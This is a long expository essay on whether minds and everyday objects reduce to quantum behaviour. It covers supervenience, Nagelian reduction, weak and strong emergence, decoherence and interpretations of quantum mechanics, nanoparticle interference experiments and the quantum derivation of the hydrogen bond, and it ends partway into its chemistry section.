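# Whether objects and minds are only quantum behaviour in aggregate, or also have a description of their own

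## The question, and the words needed to ask it

Quantum mechanics is the theory physicists developed in the 1920s to describe atoms, electrons and light. As far as anyone knows, all ordinary matter obeys it, including the matter in tables, computers and people. Philosophers and physicists disagree about what follows. Some hold that a complete quantum account of a person would leave nothing out. Others think that descriptions in terms of thoughts, programs or tables capture facts the quantum account misses, and a few think that something new begins to act once matter becomes complicated enough. They mostly discuss the question in terms of "reduction" and "emergence", which different authors use in different senses.

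A woman in a meeting remembers that her train leaves at six, decides to go, and stands up. We can explain why she stood up by what she believed and wanted. In physical terms, electrical signals pass through her brain and down her spinal cord, muscle fibres in her thighs shorten, and her knees straighten. Each of these steps is a change in the state of vast numbers of nuclei and electrons (her body contains more than 10²⁸ of them), and a complete description of that change would not use the words "train" or "decide". The account based on her reasons is a higher-level, or macro, description. The account based on particles is a lower-level, or micro, description, and it needs enormously more variables. The question is how the two descriptions are related.

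The puzzle is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedo*, in which Socrates, in prison, mocks philosophers who would explain his sitting there by his bones, joints and sinews, and forget to mention that the Athenians condemned him and that he thought it right to stay. He remarks that the same bones would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago if he had thought it better to escape. This is a good objection to an explanation that covers only his legs, but a weaker one to an explanation that includes his brain, since a Socrates who preferred to escape would presumably have differed there too.

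### Five claims in one slogan

Somebody who remarks of the woman in the meeting that "it is all just quantum mechanics" may mean any of five things:

- Composition: she has no ingredients besides those that physicists describe.
- Determination: the micro state fixes the macro state, so that her decision could not have been different without some physical difference.
- Causal closure: every physical event, the straightening of her knees included, has a sufficient physical cause, or physical causes fix its chances.
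- Derivability: the laws of psychology, such as they are, follow from the laws of physics.
- Elimination: decisions, and perhaps people and chairs as well, do not really exist.

Composition does not imply elimination, though it is easy to slide from one to the other. Composition is a claim about what the woman consists of. The conclusion that her decision is unreal requires the further premise that only the basic ingredients exist. That premise would also eliminate her chair and her cells, and composition is no reason to accept it.

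A successful derivation does not show that the thing it explains is unreal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* points out, if thoughts reduce to brain states and brain states are real, then thoughts are real. Physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules and still count it as real. Chemists, by contrast, dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, because the oxygen theory of combustion had no role for it. So if neuroscientists found the process in the woman's brain that amounts to her deciding, they would have confirmed that she decided. To eliminate deciding, they would instead have to find that nothing in her brain does anything like what people take deciding to do.

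Causal closure also doesn't imply composition. If an immaterial mind accompanied the brain but never affected it, composition would be false, but causal closure could still be true.

### What a quantum state is

Determination involves a micro state, which is a different kind of thing in quantum mechanics than in classical physics. A classical micro state is a list of each particle's position and momentum. *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a quantum state gives probabilities for the outcomes of every possible experiment on the system, but that no quantum state gives definite values to all physical quantities at once. Physicists usually write the state as a wave function. For a collection of particles, this assigns a complex number to each possible arrangement of the whole collection, and the squared size of that number gives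 the probability of finding that arrangement.

The Hamiltonian is the expression for the system's total energy. It determines how the state changes, through the Schrödinger equation:

iħ d|ψ(t)⟩/dt = H|ψ(t)⟩

Here |ψ⟩ stands for the state, H for the Hamiltonian and ħ for a constant of nature. Under this equation, the state at one time determines the state at every other time. The equation is also linear, so if |ψ₁⟩ and |ψ₂⟩ are possible states, then a|ψ₁⟩ + b|ψ₂⟩ is too, for suitable numbers a and b. Such a sum is called a superposition, and each of its terms evolves as it would alone. For example, an electron facing a screen with two slits can be in a superposition of passing through the left slit and passing through the right slit. The two terms then interfere, which changes where the electron is likely to land.

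Entanglement is superposition in a system with parts. Suppose that two electrons each have a spin that a measurement along the vertical axis will find either up or down, and compare these two states of the pair:

(|↑↓⟩ + |↓↑⟩)/√2 and (|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2

In both states, each electron measured alone is equally likely to be spin up or spin down along any axis. But when both electrons are measured along the same horizontal axis, their spins always agree in the state with the plus sign and always disagree in the state with the minus sign. Complete descriptions of each electron alone therefore leave out a fact about the pair.

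If calling the woman in the meeting "just quantum mechanics" means that she is the sum of her particles, each with a state of its own, then quantum mechanics contradicts the slogan. Any claim that the micro state determines the facts about her has to be about the joint state of the whole. There is also a dispute about whether the wave function is the complete state. The physicist John Bell argued that either the wave function that obeys Schrödinger's equation is not everything, or it is not right. Followers of Hugh Everett reject both options. Here "micro state" can mean the complete physical state, whatever that turns out to include.

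### Fixing the higher level

Philosophers call the relation in the determination claim supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger, who copies an El Greco down to the last microphysical detail. The copy must share the original's arrangement of colours, which therefore supervenes on the microphysics of the canvas. It does not share the original's author or its price at Sotheby's, because those depend on things outside the canvas.

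Many facts about people also depend on more than the physical state of their bodies. In some assemblies, for example, people vote by standing up. The physical state of the woman's body fixes the angle of her knees, but whether she has just voted depends on the physical state of a much larger region and its history.

The "can" in "there can be no difference" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a difference would break the laws of nature, or that a difference is impossible whatever the laws are. Nearly everyone accepts that minds supervene on physical states in the first, weaker sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes even followers of Descartes, who take the mind to be a separate substance. The dispute is over the stronger sense. Supervenience is also only a pattern of covariation. By a law of physics, the electrical and thermal conductivity of a metal vary together, so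 each supervenes on the other, but they cannot each be more basic than the other. *Supervenience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, recounts early critics' worry that supervenience merely indicates that one thing determines another, and is not itself the determining relation. That worry seems right, and someone who establishes supervenience still has to explain why it holds.

In the easy cases, part of the explanation is that the macro description is a summary. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, describes coarse-graining as a many-to-one map, which assigns many micro states to one macro state and discards the differences between them. For a gas, the map takes the speeds of all N molecules and returns the temperature, which is proportional to their average squared speed. The relative fluctuation in temperature is about 1/√N. That is ten per cent for a hundred molecules,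 which makes temperature a poor guide to what they will do, but only a few parts in a trillion for 10²³ molecules.

When the rule is many-to-one, different arrangements can produce the same macro state, which is called multiple realisability. These realisations often differ in more than how the same parts are arranged. Temperature, for example, has one microphysical basis in a gas and another in a solid, and even a vacuum containing no molecules can have a temperature.

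The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn applied the idea to action with an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict that he will dial another 1. A record of his muscle contractions would not support that prediction, and a physiological explanation of his behaviour would cover only one way of learning the number and one way of moving the finger. The example is a strong argument for keeping the vocabulary of reasons, but it does not count against determination, since each particular dialling may still be an entirely physical event.

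### Deriving the higher level

Reduction is a stronger claim than supervenience because it requires a derivation. The philosopher Ernest Nagel set out the standard model in 1961. On his account, a higher-level theory reduces to a lower-level one when its laws follow logically from the lower-level laws, together with auxiliary assumptions and, where the vocabularies differ, bridge laws that link the terms of the two theories.

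The gas law shows how this works. Treat a gas as N tiny molecules flying about in a volume V. Newton's mechanics, with the assumption that the molecules move equally in all directions, gives the pressure p:

pV = ⅔N × (average kinetic energy of a molecule)

Temperature does not appear in this equation. A bridge law introduces it by equating the average kinetic energy with (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Substitution gives pV = NkT, which experimenters had found without any theory of molecules.

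Real cases are rarely this simple. Galileo's law gives a body near the ground a constant acceleration, whereas Newton's theory implies that the acceleration grows slightly as the body falls, by about three parts in 100,000 over a hundred metres. The two theories contradict each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* notes, so nobody can strictly deduce Galileo's from Newton's. Nagel came to accept approximate derivations, and Kenneth Schaffner revised the model to require deriving only a corrected theory that closely resembles the old one. Reduction therefore now usually means a derivation that holds at least approximately in a stated domain.

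Multiple realisability is a problem for the bridge laws. Hilary Putnam observed in 1967 that octopuses and mammals both seem to feel pain, though their nervous systems are very different. Jerry Fodor added in 1974 that a bridge law for a mental state would have to link it to a long string of unrelated physical conditions joined by "or", and that no such string is likely to appear in a law of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects some decent replies. Robert Richardson pointed out that Nagel's deduction needs only one-way links, from the physical condition to the mental one. David Lewis noted that pain might be one thing in humans and another in molluscs, just as this week's winning lottery number differs from last week's. The example of temperature supports these replies, because temperature is multiply realised and its reduction is a textbook success. The objection is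 therefore strong against the idea that pain is a single physical kind in every creature, but much weaker against derivability.

But nobody has the bridge laws, one-way or otherwise, for the woman and her train. The physicist Steven Weinberg, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought this matters much less than critics of reductionism suppose, because they conflate two doctrines. Petty reductionism holds that things behave as they do because of the properties of their constituents. A diamond, for example, is hard because its carbon atoms fit together neatly. Grand reductionism holds that all of nature is the way it is because of simple universal laws, to which all other scientific laws in some sense reduce, with allowance for initial conditions and historical accidents. Einstein's explanation of Newton's theory of gravitation was an example of grand reductionism, because it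 relied on a new principle rather than on smaller constituents. Weinberg thought petty reductionism had probably gone as far as it could in physics, since a quark in a proton, examined closely enough, is surrounded by a cloud of other particles that sometimes includes protons.

Weinberg also separated reductionism as a view of nature from reductionism as a programme of research. A forecaster does better thinking about cold fronts than about molecules, but there are no laws of cold fronts independent of physics. The philosopher Mary Midgley had asked how the language of physics could convey that George "was allowed home from prison at last on Sunday". Weinberg answered that he knew of no physicist who was trying to do this.

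The answer is fair, and it shows that grand reductionism is a modest position. It includes determination and derivability in principle, but not elimination, and Weinberg wrote that mind and life "do emerge". His evidence is historical: physicists and chemists have traced one set of principles after another back to a common source. That record is impressive for chemistry and heredity but thin for the mind, and Weinberg himself called consciousness the greatest challenge to reductionism. The record also leaves room for the physicist Philip Anderson's complaint, in "More Is Different", that one may accept the basic laws and still be unable to rebuild the world from them.

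### Two kinds of emergence

Many scientists use "emergence" to mean that a whole has properties its parts lack. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) defines the term by this novelty, giving the example of a piece of gold, which is shiny although a single gold atom isn't. This definition is too broad, because almost everything meets it. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) remarks that even filing cabinets and decks of cards would qualify.

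He distinguishes two narrower notions. A phenomenon is weakly emergent when it is unexpected, given the principles of the lower level. It is strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow from truths about the lower level, even in principle. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, had defined the weak notion more exactly, as a macro state that can be derived from the micro dynamics and the external conditions, but only by simulation. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier, and a living cell dies unless two or three were. The only known way to find out whether the R pentomino, a certain pattern of five living cells, will grow for ever is to run the rule. The pattern settles down after 1,103 steps.

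Whether something is unexpected depends on the observer, but whether it meets Bedau's condition does not, because even a being of unlimited intelligence would have to run the simulation. In both versions of weak emergence, the rule and the starting pattern determine everything that happens on the grid.

Strong emergence would be a far bigger discovery. Chalmers argues that if some phenomenon did not follow from the complete physical facts, nature would need further fundamental laws to connect the two. The philosopher C. D. Broad had proposed laws of this kind in 1925. Many strong emergentists also believe in downward causation, in which the higher-level state changes how the parts behave. This conflicts with causal closure. Bedau finds such powers "uncomfortably like magic", and complains that their defenders kept citing the same two authors from some twenty-five years earlier. That is a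 good reason to doubt that strong emergence has been useful in science, but it does not prove that strong emergence never occurs. Chalmers thinks conscious experience is the one clear case, because it is especially difficult to deduce what an experience is like.

Chalmers also eases the dispute about derivability by distinguishing a failure to derive higher-level laws from a failure to derive higher-level facts. Only the second would be strong emergence. Even if the laws governing molecules did not follow in any obvious way from the laws governing atoms, someone who knew where every atom was at every moment could still, plausibly, work out where all the molecules were.

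These terms are enough to state the main positions. Eliminativists accept composition and causal closure, but deny that higher-level things exist. Reductive physicalists hold that those things exist but are nothing over and above physical things, so we could derive their laws from a good enough theory. Non-reductive physicalists accept composition, determination and causal closure, and hold that each particular decision is a physical event. But they deny that kinds such as "decision" match any physical kind, or that psychology reduces to physics. The weak emergentists described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* hold a similar view, and stress that the higher-level sciences have their own laws and explanations. Strong emergentists accept that the woman consists of matter, but hold that matter in her condition has qualities or powers that the laws of physics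 alone do not supply. Substance dualists deny composition, because they think that what decided to catch the train was not made of particles.

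## How quantum mechanics produces a macroscopic world

Reductive physicalists, non-reductive physicalists and weak emergentists all assume that tables and chairs result from the behaviour of their particles without any further law. The assumption needs an argument, because the Schrödinger equation allows states in which a table is in two rooms at once, and nobody has observed such a table. To justify it, physicists first show that an object with a compact wave function moves almost exactly as Newton's laws require. They then show why a large object with a spread-out wave function behaves, as far as anyone can observe, like one with a compact wave function.

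### Compact wave functions and Newton's laws

The first stage dates from 1927, when Paul Ehrenfest derived two equations for the average position ⟨x⟩ and average momentum ⟨p⟩ of a particle of mass m:

d⟨x⟩/dt = ⟨p⟩/m

d⟨p⟩/dt = −⟨V′(x)⟩

Here V(x) is the particle's potential energy, and −V′(x), the negative of its slope, is the force at x. Newton's laws have the same form, but they use the force at the particle's position, whereas Ehrenfest's theorem uses the average force over the whole wave function. For a wave packet of width σ, the average of V′ differs from its value at the centre by roughly ½σ²V‴, where V‴ is the third derivative of the potential. If the packet is narrow enough, this difference is negligible and the packet follows a Newtonian path. If half the wave function is in one room and half in the next, the theorem is still true but no longer useful. The average position may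 be inside the wall, and the average force may not equal the force anywhere the object could be found.

So everything depends on packets staying narrow, and by themselves they do not. A free packet that starts with width σ₀ has, after a time t, the width

σ₀√(1 + (ħt/2mσ₀²)²)

An electron confined to the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, doubles its spread in about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. A one-gram object confined to the same width takes about ten thousand years, which suggests that spreading hardly matters for everyday objects such as tables.

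In a chaotic system, small differences in starting position grow exponentially, and so does the width of a wave packet. Franklin (2023), in *Incoherent?*, discusses Hyperion, a potato-shaped moon of Saturn that tumbles chaotically. If Hyperion were isolated, the quantum and classical descriptions of its motion would differ radically in less than 20 years.

Superpositions can also grow from the atomic scale to the everyday one in a single step. Suppose a Geiger counter clicks if a certain atom decays and stays silent if it doesn't. Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, an atom in a superposition of decayed and undecayed puts the counter into a superposition of clicking and silence, and anyone listening into a superposition of hearing a click and hearing nothing. Ehrenfest's theorem does not rule this out. Zurek writes in *Decoherence and the Transition from Quantum to Classical* that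 the classical equations of motion are necessary but not sufficient for classical behaviour. Physicists must also explain why we only observe well-localised states.

### Entanglement with air and light

The explanation starts from the fact that large objects are never isolated. Imagine a dust grain in a superposition of two positions, here and there. An air molecule that bounces off a grain here ends up in a different state from one that bounces off a grain there. By linearity, the grain and its surroundings, which start in the state E₀, become entangled:

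(|here⟩ + |there⟩)|E₀⟩/√2 → (|here⟩|E_here⟩ + |there⟩|E_there⟩)/√2

To describe the grain without its surroundings, physicists use a density matrix, ρ(x, x′), a table with a row and a column for every position. The diagonal entries, where x and x′ are the same, give the probability of finding the grain at each place. The off-diagonal entries pair different places and determine whether those alternatives interfere. When the grain becomes entangled with its surroundings, the entry that pairs here with there is multiplied by the overlap between E_here and E_there. The overlap is 1 if the surroundings are in the same state either way, and 0 if the two states are perfectly distinguishable.

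One collision with a particle of long wavelength barely distinguishes two nearby positions, so it brings the factor only slightly below 1. But the factors from successive collisions multiply. Joos (1999), in *Elements of Environmental Decoherence*, gives the result:

ρ(x, x′, t) = ρ(x, x′, 0) exp[−Λt(x − x′)²]

The off-diagonal entries therefore decay at the rate Λ(x − x′)², so doubling the separation quadruples the rate. The constant Λ, the localisation rate, depends on how many particles arrive, how short their wavelengths are and how strongly the object scatters them. The decay happens whether or not anyone observes the scattered particles, and even if the particles don't noticeably push the grain, since decoherence can occur without friction.

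In 1985 Joos and H. Dieter Zeh estimated Λ for several kinds of surroundings. Joos reproduces their figures, in units of cm⁻²s⁻¹:

| Surroundings | Dust grain (10 micrometres) | Large molecule (10 nanometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 10³⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| Laboratory vacuum, 1,000 particles per cm³ | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ |
| Sunlight on Earth | 10²¹ | 10¹³ |
| Heat radiation at 300 K | 10¹⁹ | 10⁶ |
| Cosmic background radiation | 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² |

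Even the faint radiation left over from the early universe suppresses interference between different positions of a dust grain. For two positions a micrometre apart, the rate is 10⁶ cm⁻² s⁻¹ × (10⁻⁴ cm)², or 0.01 per second, so interference fades in a minute or two. For positions a tenth of a millimetre apart, it fades in a hundredth of a second.

The figure for air needs two qualifications. Schlosshauer (2019), in *Quantum Decoherence*, reports that a flaw in the original derivation made the rates too large by a factor of 2π, which hardly matters beside 10³⁶. More importantly, the square law holds only for separations smaller than the wavelength of the scattered particles. *Introduction to decoherence theory* (Hornberger) explains that at larger separations a single collision is enough to distinguish the positions, so the rate levels off at the collision rate. Air molecules at room temperature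 have wavelengths of about 0.02 nanometres and strike a grain of this size roughly 10¹⁸ times a second, so a superposition of the grain with any wider separation lasts about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds.

### One gram, one centimetre

Zurek treats a different model, in which the same surroundings that destroy interference also slow the object down by friction. If friction takes a time τ_R to slow the object, interference between positions a distance Δx apart disappears in the time

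τ_D = τ_R × (ħ / (Δx√(2mk_BT)))²

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. His example is an object with a mass of one gram at 300 K, in a superposition of positions one centimetre apart. In metres, kilograms and seconds, the calculation runs as follows:

- k_BT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹, so √(2mk_BT) is 2.9 × 10⁻¹².
- ħ divided by this is a length, 3.7 × 10⁻²³ metres.
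- As a fraction of a centimetre, that length is 3.7 × 10⁻²¹.
- Its square is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴¹.

According to Zurek, interference would vanish about 10⁴⁰ times faster than friction would slow the object. He concludes that even if friction took 10¹⁷ seconds, about the age of the universe, interference would vanish in about 10⁻²³ seconds.

Zurek advises taking these figures with "a grain of salt" in *Decoherence, einselection, and the quantum origins of the classical*, because the assumptions behind the formula often fail and the square law may level off here too. Friction takes minutes to slow a gram of water in ordinary air, and the formula would give a decoherence time of around 10⁻³⁸ seconds. But only about 10²⁴ molecules hit such a drop each second, so collisions cannot destroy the interference in much less than 10⁻²⁴ seconds. The formula is wrong by many orders of magnitude in this case, though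 the error makes no practical difference.

Experimenters have also observed decoherence. Zurek reports that Michel Brune, Serge Haroche and their colleagues in Paris put the microwave field in a cavity into a superposition and followed its loss of coherence, which agreed with the basic theory. Schlosshauer mentions experiments with fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules, in which physicists controlled decoherence by letting the molecules collide with a gas.

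### Recovering classical motion

After decoherence, the density matrix of a widely spread object is almost the same as that of a collection of narrow packets, each of which moves as Ehrenfest's theorem describes. The surroundings also determine which states last. Zurek compares states by how quickly each becomes entangled with the surroundings and so unpredictable. For a weakly damped oscillator, the most durable states are packets narrow in both position and momentum, which are as close to a classical particle as quantum mechanics allows.

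In 1998, Salman Habib, Kosuke Shizume and Wojciech Zurek simulated a particle that a periodic force pushes chaotically between two wells. After eight periods of the force, the isolated quantum particle's distribution over position and momentum was full of interference fringes and looked little like the classical one. When they added modest decoherence, the quantum and classical distributions nearly agreed, although faint traces of interference remained.

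The physicist Michael Berry applied the same reasoning to Hyperion. Franklin repeats Berry's estimate that sunlight alone would decohere the moon in 10⁻⁵³ seconds, and his warning that only the extreme smallness of the number should be taken seriously. The warning is necessary because only about 10³⁰ photons from the Sun reach Hyperion each second, which would put the limit nearer 10⁻³⁰ seconds. Either time is short enough to stop the moon's wave function from spreading coherently over 20 years.

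None of these steps includes a law about grains, moons or tables. They do assume that the object and its surroundings don't start out entangled in some specially arranged way. Joos remarks that essentially the same initial conditions account for the thermodynamic arrow of time. The derivations also concern simple models, and Franklin acknowledges that scaling them up to complicated real systems is far from trivial. The case that a table behaves in the same way therefore rests partly on extrapolating from these models and from laboratory tests.

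### Why there is only one outcome

Once the dust grain has decohered completely, its density matrix is identical to that of a grain that is either here or there, with a probability of one half each, when nobody knows which. The complete state of the grain and the air still contains both terms, because nothing in the calculation has removed either, so the matching density matrix does not show that the grain is really in one of the two places. As Joos writes, "Of course, this does not resolve the measurement problem!" The interference has moved into correlations with so many molecules and photons that no one could recover it.

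The measurement problem is that three plausible claims conflict: the wave function is the complete physical state, it always obeys the Schrödinger equation, and measurements have single outcomes. If the first two are true, the Geiger counter ends in a superposition of clicking and silence instead of a single outcome. Niels Bohr avoided this by treating the measuring apparatus as classical from the start. John von Neumann added a second process, which replaces the superposition with one of its terms when a measurement occurs. Neither approach precisely defines which physical interactions count as measurements. The three best-known alternatives each give up one of the claims.

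**Collapse theories** change the Schrödinger equation. In the version that GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed in 1986, each particle's wave function shrinks at random to a width of about 10⁻⁷ metres, on average once in 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. An isolated atom would hardly ever be affected. But a gram of matter contains about 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, so it would undergo tens of millions of collapses each second. Because the particles' positions are entangled, a single collapse localises the whole object. The squared size of the wave function determines where the collapses are likely to happen.

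**Pilot-wave theory**, which Louis de Broglie introduced and David Bohm developed, keeps the Schrödinger equation but denies that the wave function is everything. Particles always have definite positions, and a second law fixes the velocity of the k-th particle:

dQₖ/dt = (ħ/mₖ) Im(∇ₖψ/ψ)

In Bohmian mechanics, each particle's velocity depends on the wave function ψ at the actual positions of all the particles together. When a grain's wave function splits into two separate packets, the grain's particles are in one packet and the other is empty. Decoherence is still needed, because without it the empty packet could later overlap the occupied one and change how the particles move. The theory also requires the initial positions to follow the squared size of the wave function in order to recover the usual quantum statistics.

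**Everett's theory** keeps the wave function and the Schrödinger equation unchanged, but denies that a measurement has a single outcome. One term of the final state contains an observer who has heard a click, and the other contains an observer who has not. Wallace (2002), in *Everett and Structure*, treats these branches as patterns that emerge in the wave function once decoherence has made interference between them negligible. Everettians have to explain what it means to call an outcome probable when every outcome happens.

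Quantum dynamics alone produces a macroscopic world only if Everett was right, and in that case it produces a great many. The other two accounts have to add something to get a single table in a single place. One adds a random process affecting particles, and the other adds particle positions and a law for their motion. Neither addition is defined in terms of tables or minds, so a table would still be only weakly emergent.

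That would not be true of every proposed solution. In 1961 Eugene Wigner considered the idea that consciousness causes collapse, which would make the mind a new cause at the higher level. Barbara Drossel and George Ellis have proposed that the macroscopic context of a measurement causes it. Decoherence removes one motive for Wigner's idea. Zurek argues that superpositions of a neuron's states would vanish far too quickly for anyone to become aware of them, so no special power of consciousness is needed to explain why people don't notice any. This doesn't refute Wigner, because decoherence does not select an outcome. But collapse theories of the first kind select one without consciousness, and it is hard to see what his version would explain that they cannot.

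### Whether the argument is circular

Everettians rely on decoherence more heavily than anyone else, but Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault argued in 2015 that they cannot do so without circular reasoning. Decoherence makes the interference terms extremely small, but not zero. Anyone who describes the branches as separate therefore neglects these terms, and needs a reason to think they do not matter.

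The Born rule gives a natural reason to neglect terms with tiny coefficients in the wave function. Under the rule, the probability of an outcome is the squared size of its coefficient, so these terms are extremely improbable. But David Deutsch and David Wallace justify the rule by considering how a rational agent would bet when the world is about to branch, which presupposes agents and branches. An Everettian who follows them would be arguing in a circle if they also used the rule to establish that there are branches. Dawid and Thébault concluded that nobody can establish the effects of decoherence without first deriving or assuming the Born rule.

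Franklin accepts that the argument would be viciously circular if this were the only reason for neglecting the small terms. But he thinks the dynamics provide a better reason, because the small terms hardly affect how the rest of the state evolves. He also points out that squared coefficients cannot always be probabilities. While an electron is between the two slits and the screen, adding a probability for the left path to a probability for the right path gives the wrong pattern. In decoherence calculations, the squared coefficients therefore serve to weight terms, much as physicists weight the parts of a bouncing ball by mass to find its centre of mass.

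The weighting still needs some connection with observation, and Franklin finds one in the moon Hyperion. Astronomers see Hyperion moving chaotically, which the calculation predicts only when it includes decoherence. On his account that prediction is not statistical, so the observation supports using decoherence without any prior theory of probability.

His reply has mathematical support, because evolution under the Schrödinger equation preserves the length of every state vector, including the difference between two states. Two states that are close now will therefore stay exactly as close forever. Neglecting a small term now cannot produce a large error later, if both are measured by this length. This reasoning does not use probability.

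But because the Schrödinger equation is linear, a term with a tiny coefficient evolves just as it would with a large one. Wave functions usually have faint tails that extend over almost every possible arrangement of matter. If a neglected part of the wave function contained a well-formed Hyperion that did not tumble chaotically, it would be just as much a moon despite its small coefficient. Franklin knows of no good reason to believe in such branches, and adds that even if they exist, the chaotic Hyperion we observe has still emerged.

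He seems to have answered the charge as far as the existence of branches is concerned. He has not explained why an observer should expect to be in a branch with a large coefficient, and he says he leaves probability for another occasion. Most of the evidence for quantum mechanics is statistical, so Everettians cannot postpone the question of probability for long. The other two theories avoid the circularity because their probabilities come from the law of collapse or from the initial positions of the particles.

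### The largest things that have interfered

Unlike the other two, collapse theories predict that interference must fail for large enough objects, even in perfect isolation. Markus Arndt's group at the University of Vienna has spent years looking for such a failure. From 2019 to 2025, the heaviest objects it had shown interfering were molecules of more than 25,000 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom). *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues, 2025) then reported interference with lumps of sodium averaging 172,000 daltons. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

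Each lump contained more than 7,000 atoms, was about 8 nanometres across and flew at around 160 metres a second. Its wavelength was 10 to 22 femtometres, hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the lump. Ordinary diffraction would have required a beam less than 100 nanometres wide, so the team used three gratings instead. The gratings were standing waves of ultraviolet light, each with a period of 133 nanometres, spaced 0.983 metres apart.

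The light ionised clusters in the bright parts of the first grating, and an electric field removed them. The remaining clusters had passed through narrow dark regions. This confinement made their sideways momentum uncertain, so each cluster's wave function spread across several periods of the second grating. That grating shifted the wave function's phase by different amounts at different places, and a striped density pattern formed further on. The team moved the third grating across the pattern and counted the clusters that got through.

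The count rose and fell by up to ten per cent around its average. Classical particles can produce stripes too, because gratings cast shadows and the light in the second grating can focus particles like a row of tiny lenses. To distinguish the two explanations, Pedalino and colleagues varied the laser power in the second grating and measured how the contrast changed. After they scaled both predictions by the same factor of 0.78 to allow for vibration, misalignment and other imperfections, the quantum curve fitted the measurements and the classical curve clearly did not.

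The record stands at 172,000 daltons. Clusters of between 400,000 and a million daltons produced much stronger stripes, with a contrast of 66 per cent, but they do not count towards the record because in this apparatus the quantum and classical predictions are the same at those masses. Slowing these heavier clusters to about 25 metres a second would make the predictions differ again.

The clusters also had to avoid decohering in flight. Based on a rough estimate from its size, a cluster would hit a gas molecule on fewer than one flight in ten at the pressure in the vacuum chamber. In ordinary air, it would collide with gas molecules several billion times during the hundredth of a second that a flight lasts.

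Which object counts as the largest depends on what one measures. Yadin and Fadel (2026), in *Macroscopic quantum coherence and entanglement in mechanical systems*, argue that physicists have to define a macroscopic quantum state before they can judge how well experiments test quantum mechanics at large scales. Another group has put a vibrating crystal into a superposition. The crystal's effective mass was 16 micrograms, more than ten trillion times the mass of a sodium cluster. But its two states were only about 10⁻¹⁸ metres apart, far less than the width of a proton, whereas each cluster spread over more than ten times its own diameter.

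Pedalino and colleagues use a measure called macroscopicity, which compares experiments by how strongly they constrain a broad class of collapse-like changes to the Schrödinger equation. Each change has a characteristic time, and a shorter time means a stronger effect. The sodium data make times below 2.8 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 90 million years, improbable at the 95 per cent level. The macroscopicity is the base-10 logarithm of this limit in seconds, 15.5. The limit is about ten times longer than the previous best.

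This result still leaves collapse largely untested. On the original 1986 figures, a cluster of 172,000 protons and neutrons would have had about a two in ten trillion chance of collapsing during its flight, so the experiment could not have detected the effect. In the University of Vienna's *Metal clumps in quantum state*, Sebastian Pedalino says that quantum mechanics holds at this scale and "does not require alternative models". He is right about this scale, but the proposed alternatives mostly concern larger scales.

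The group plans to try small viruses, which have similar masses. *Proposal for matter-wave interferometry with a rare-earth-doped microparticle* (2026) describes a way to interfere a far larger particle. Pedalino told BBC Science Focus, in *The world's biggest Schrödinger's cat just pushed quantum physics to the limit* (2026), that if quantum mechanics passed every such test, it would mean "quantum mechanics is universal". That would be a strong reason to reject collapse theories, but it would not decide between Everett's theory and pilot-wave theory, which predict the same stripes. A one-gram object is still more than 10¹⁸ times heavier than anything in the Vienna beam.

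## How much of chemistry and solid matter has been derived from quantum mechanics

If everyday objects obey quantum mechanics, it should be possible in principle to derive their properties from it. Chemistry and the physics of solids are the best places to check, because theorists have been attempting such derivations there for a century. A result that hasn't been derived may be unproved, meaning nobody has found the proof yet, or uncomputable, meaning no general procedure could give the right answer every time. It would be strongly emergent only if the microscopic facts didn't determine it.

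### Broad and the hydrogen molecule

In 1925, Broad thought that chemistry was full of strongly emergent properties. He argued in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* that, as far as anyone knew, even the most complete knowledge of sodium, chlorine and their other compounds would not let a chemist deduce how common salt behaves, so the chemist had to make some and observe it. Rizi traces the idea back to John Stuart Mill, who contrasted mechanical effects, which add up, with chemical effects, which are qualitatively new.

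Two years later, Walter Heitler and Fritz London worked out why two hydrogen atoms stick together. Let a be the wave function of an electron bound to the left nucleus, and b that of an electron bound to the right one. If electron 1 is on the left and electron 2 on the right, the pair has the wave function a(1)b(2), which gives hardly any bond. But electrons are identical, so b(1)a(2) is an equally good description, and the two can be superposed:

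ψ₊ = a(1)b(2) + b(1)a(2)

ψ₋ = a(1)b(2) − b(1)a(2)

Heitler and London calculated how the energy of each state depends on the distance between the nuclei. In the state ψ₋, the energy rises as the atoms approach, so they repel each other. In the state ψ₊, the energy falls to a minimum when the nuclei are about 0.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, and separating the atoms from that distance takes about 3.1 electronvolts. The measured values are 0.74 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres and 4.75 electronvolts. The calculation used kinetic energy and the electrical forces between charges, but no law specific to hydrogen molecules.

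Early calculations of the hydrogen molecule's binding energy agreed only roughly with experiment, but the agreement improved. By 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge had calculated a value of 4.72 electronvolts. In 1968 Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated a value slightly larger than the one Gerhard Herzberg had measured. Herzberg repeated the measurement and found that their calculation was right. Calculation and experiment now agree to about one part in a billion.

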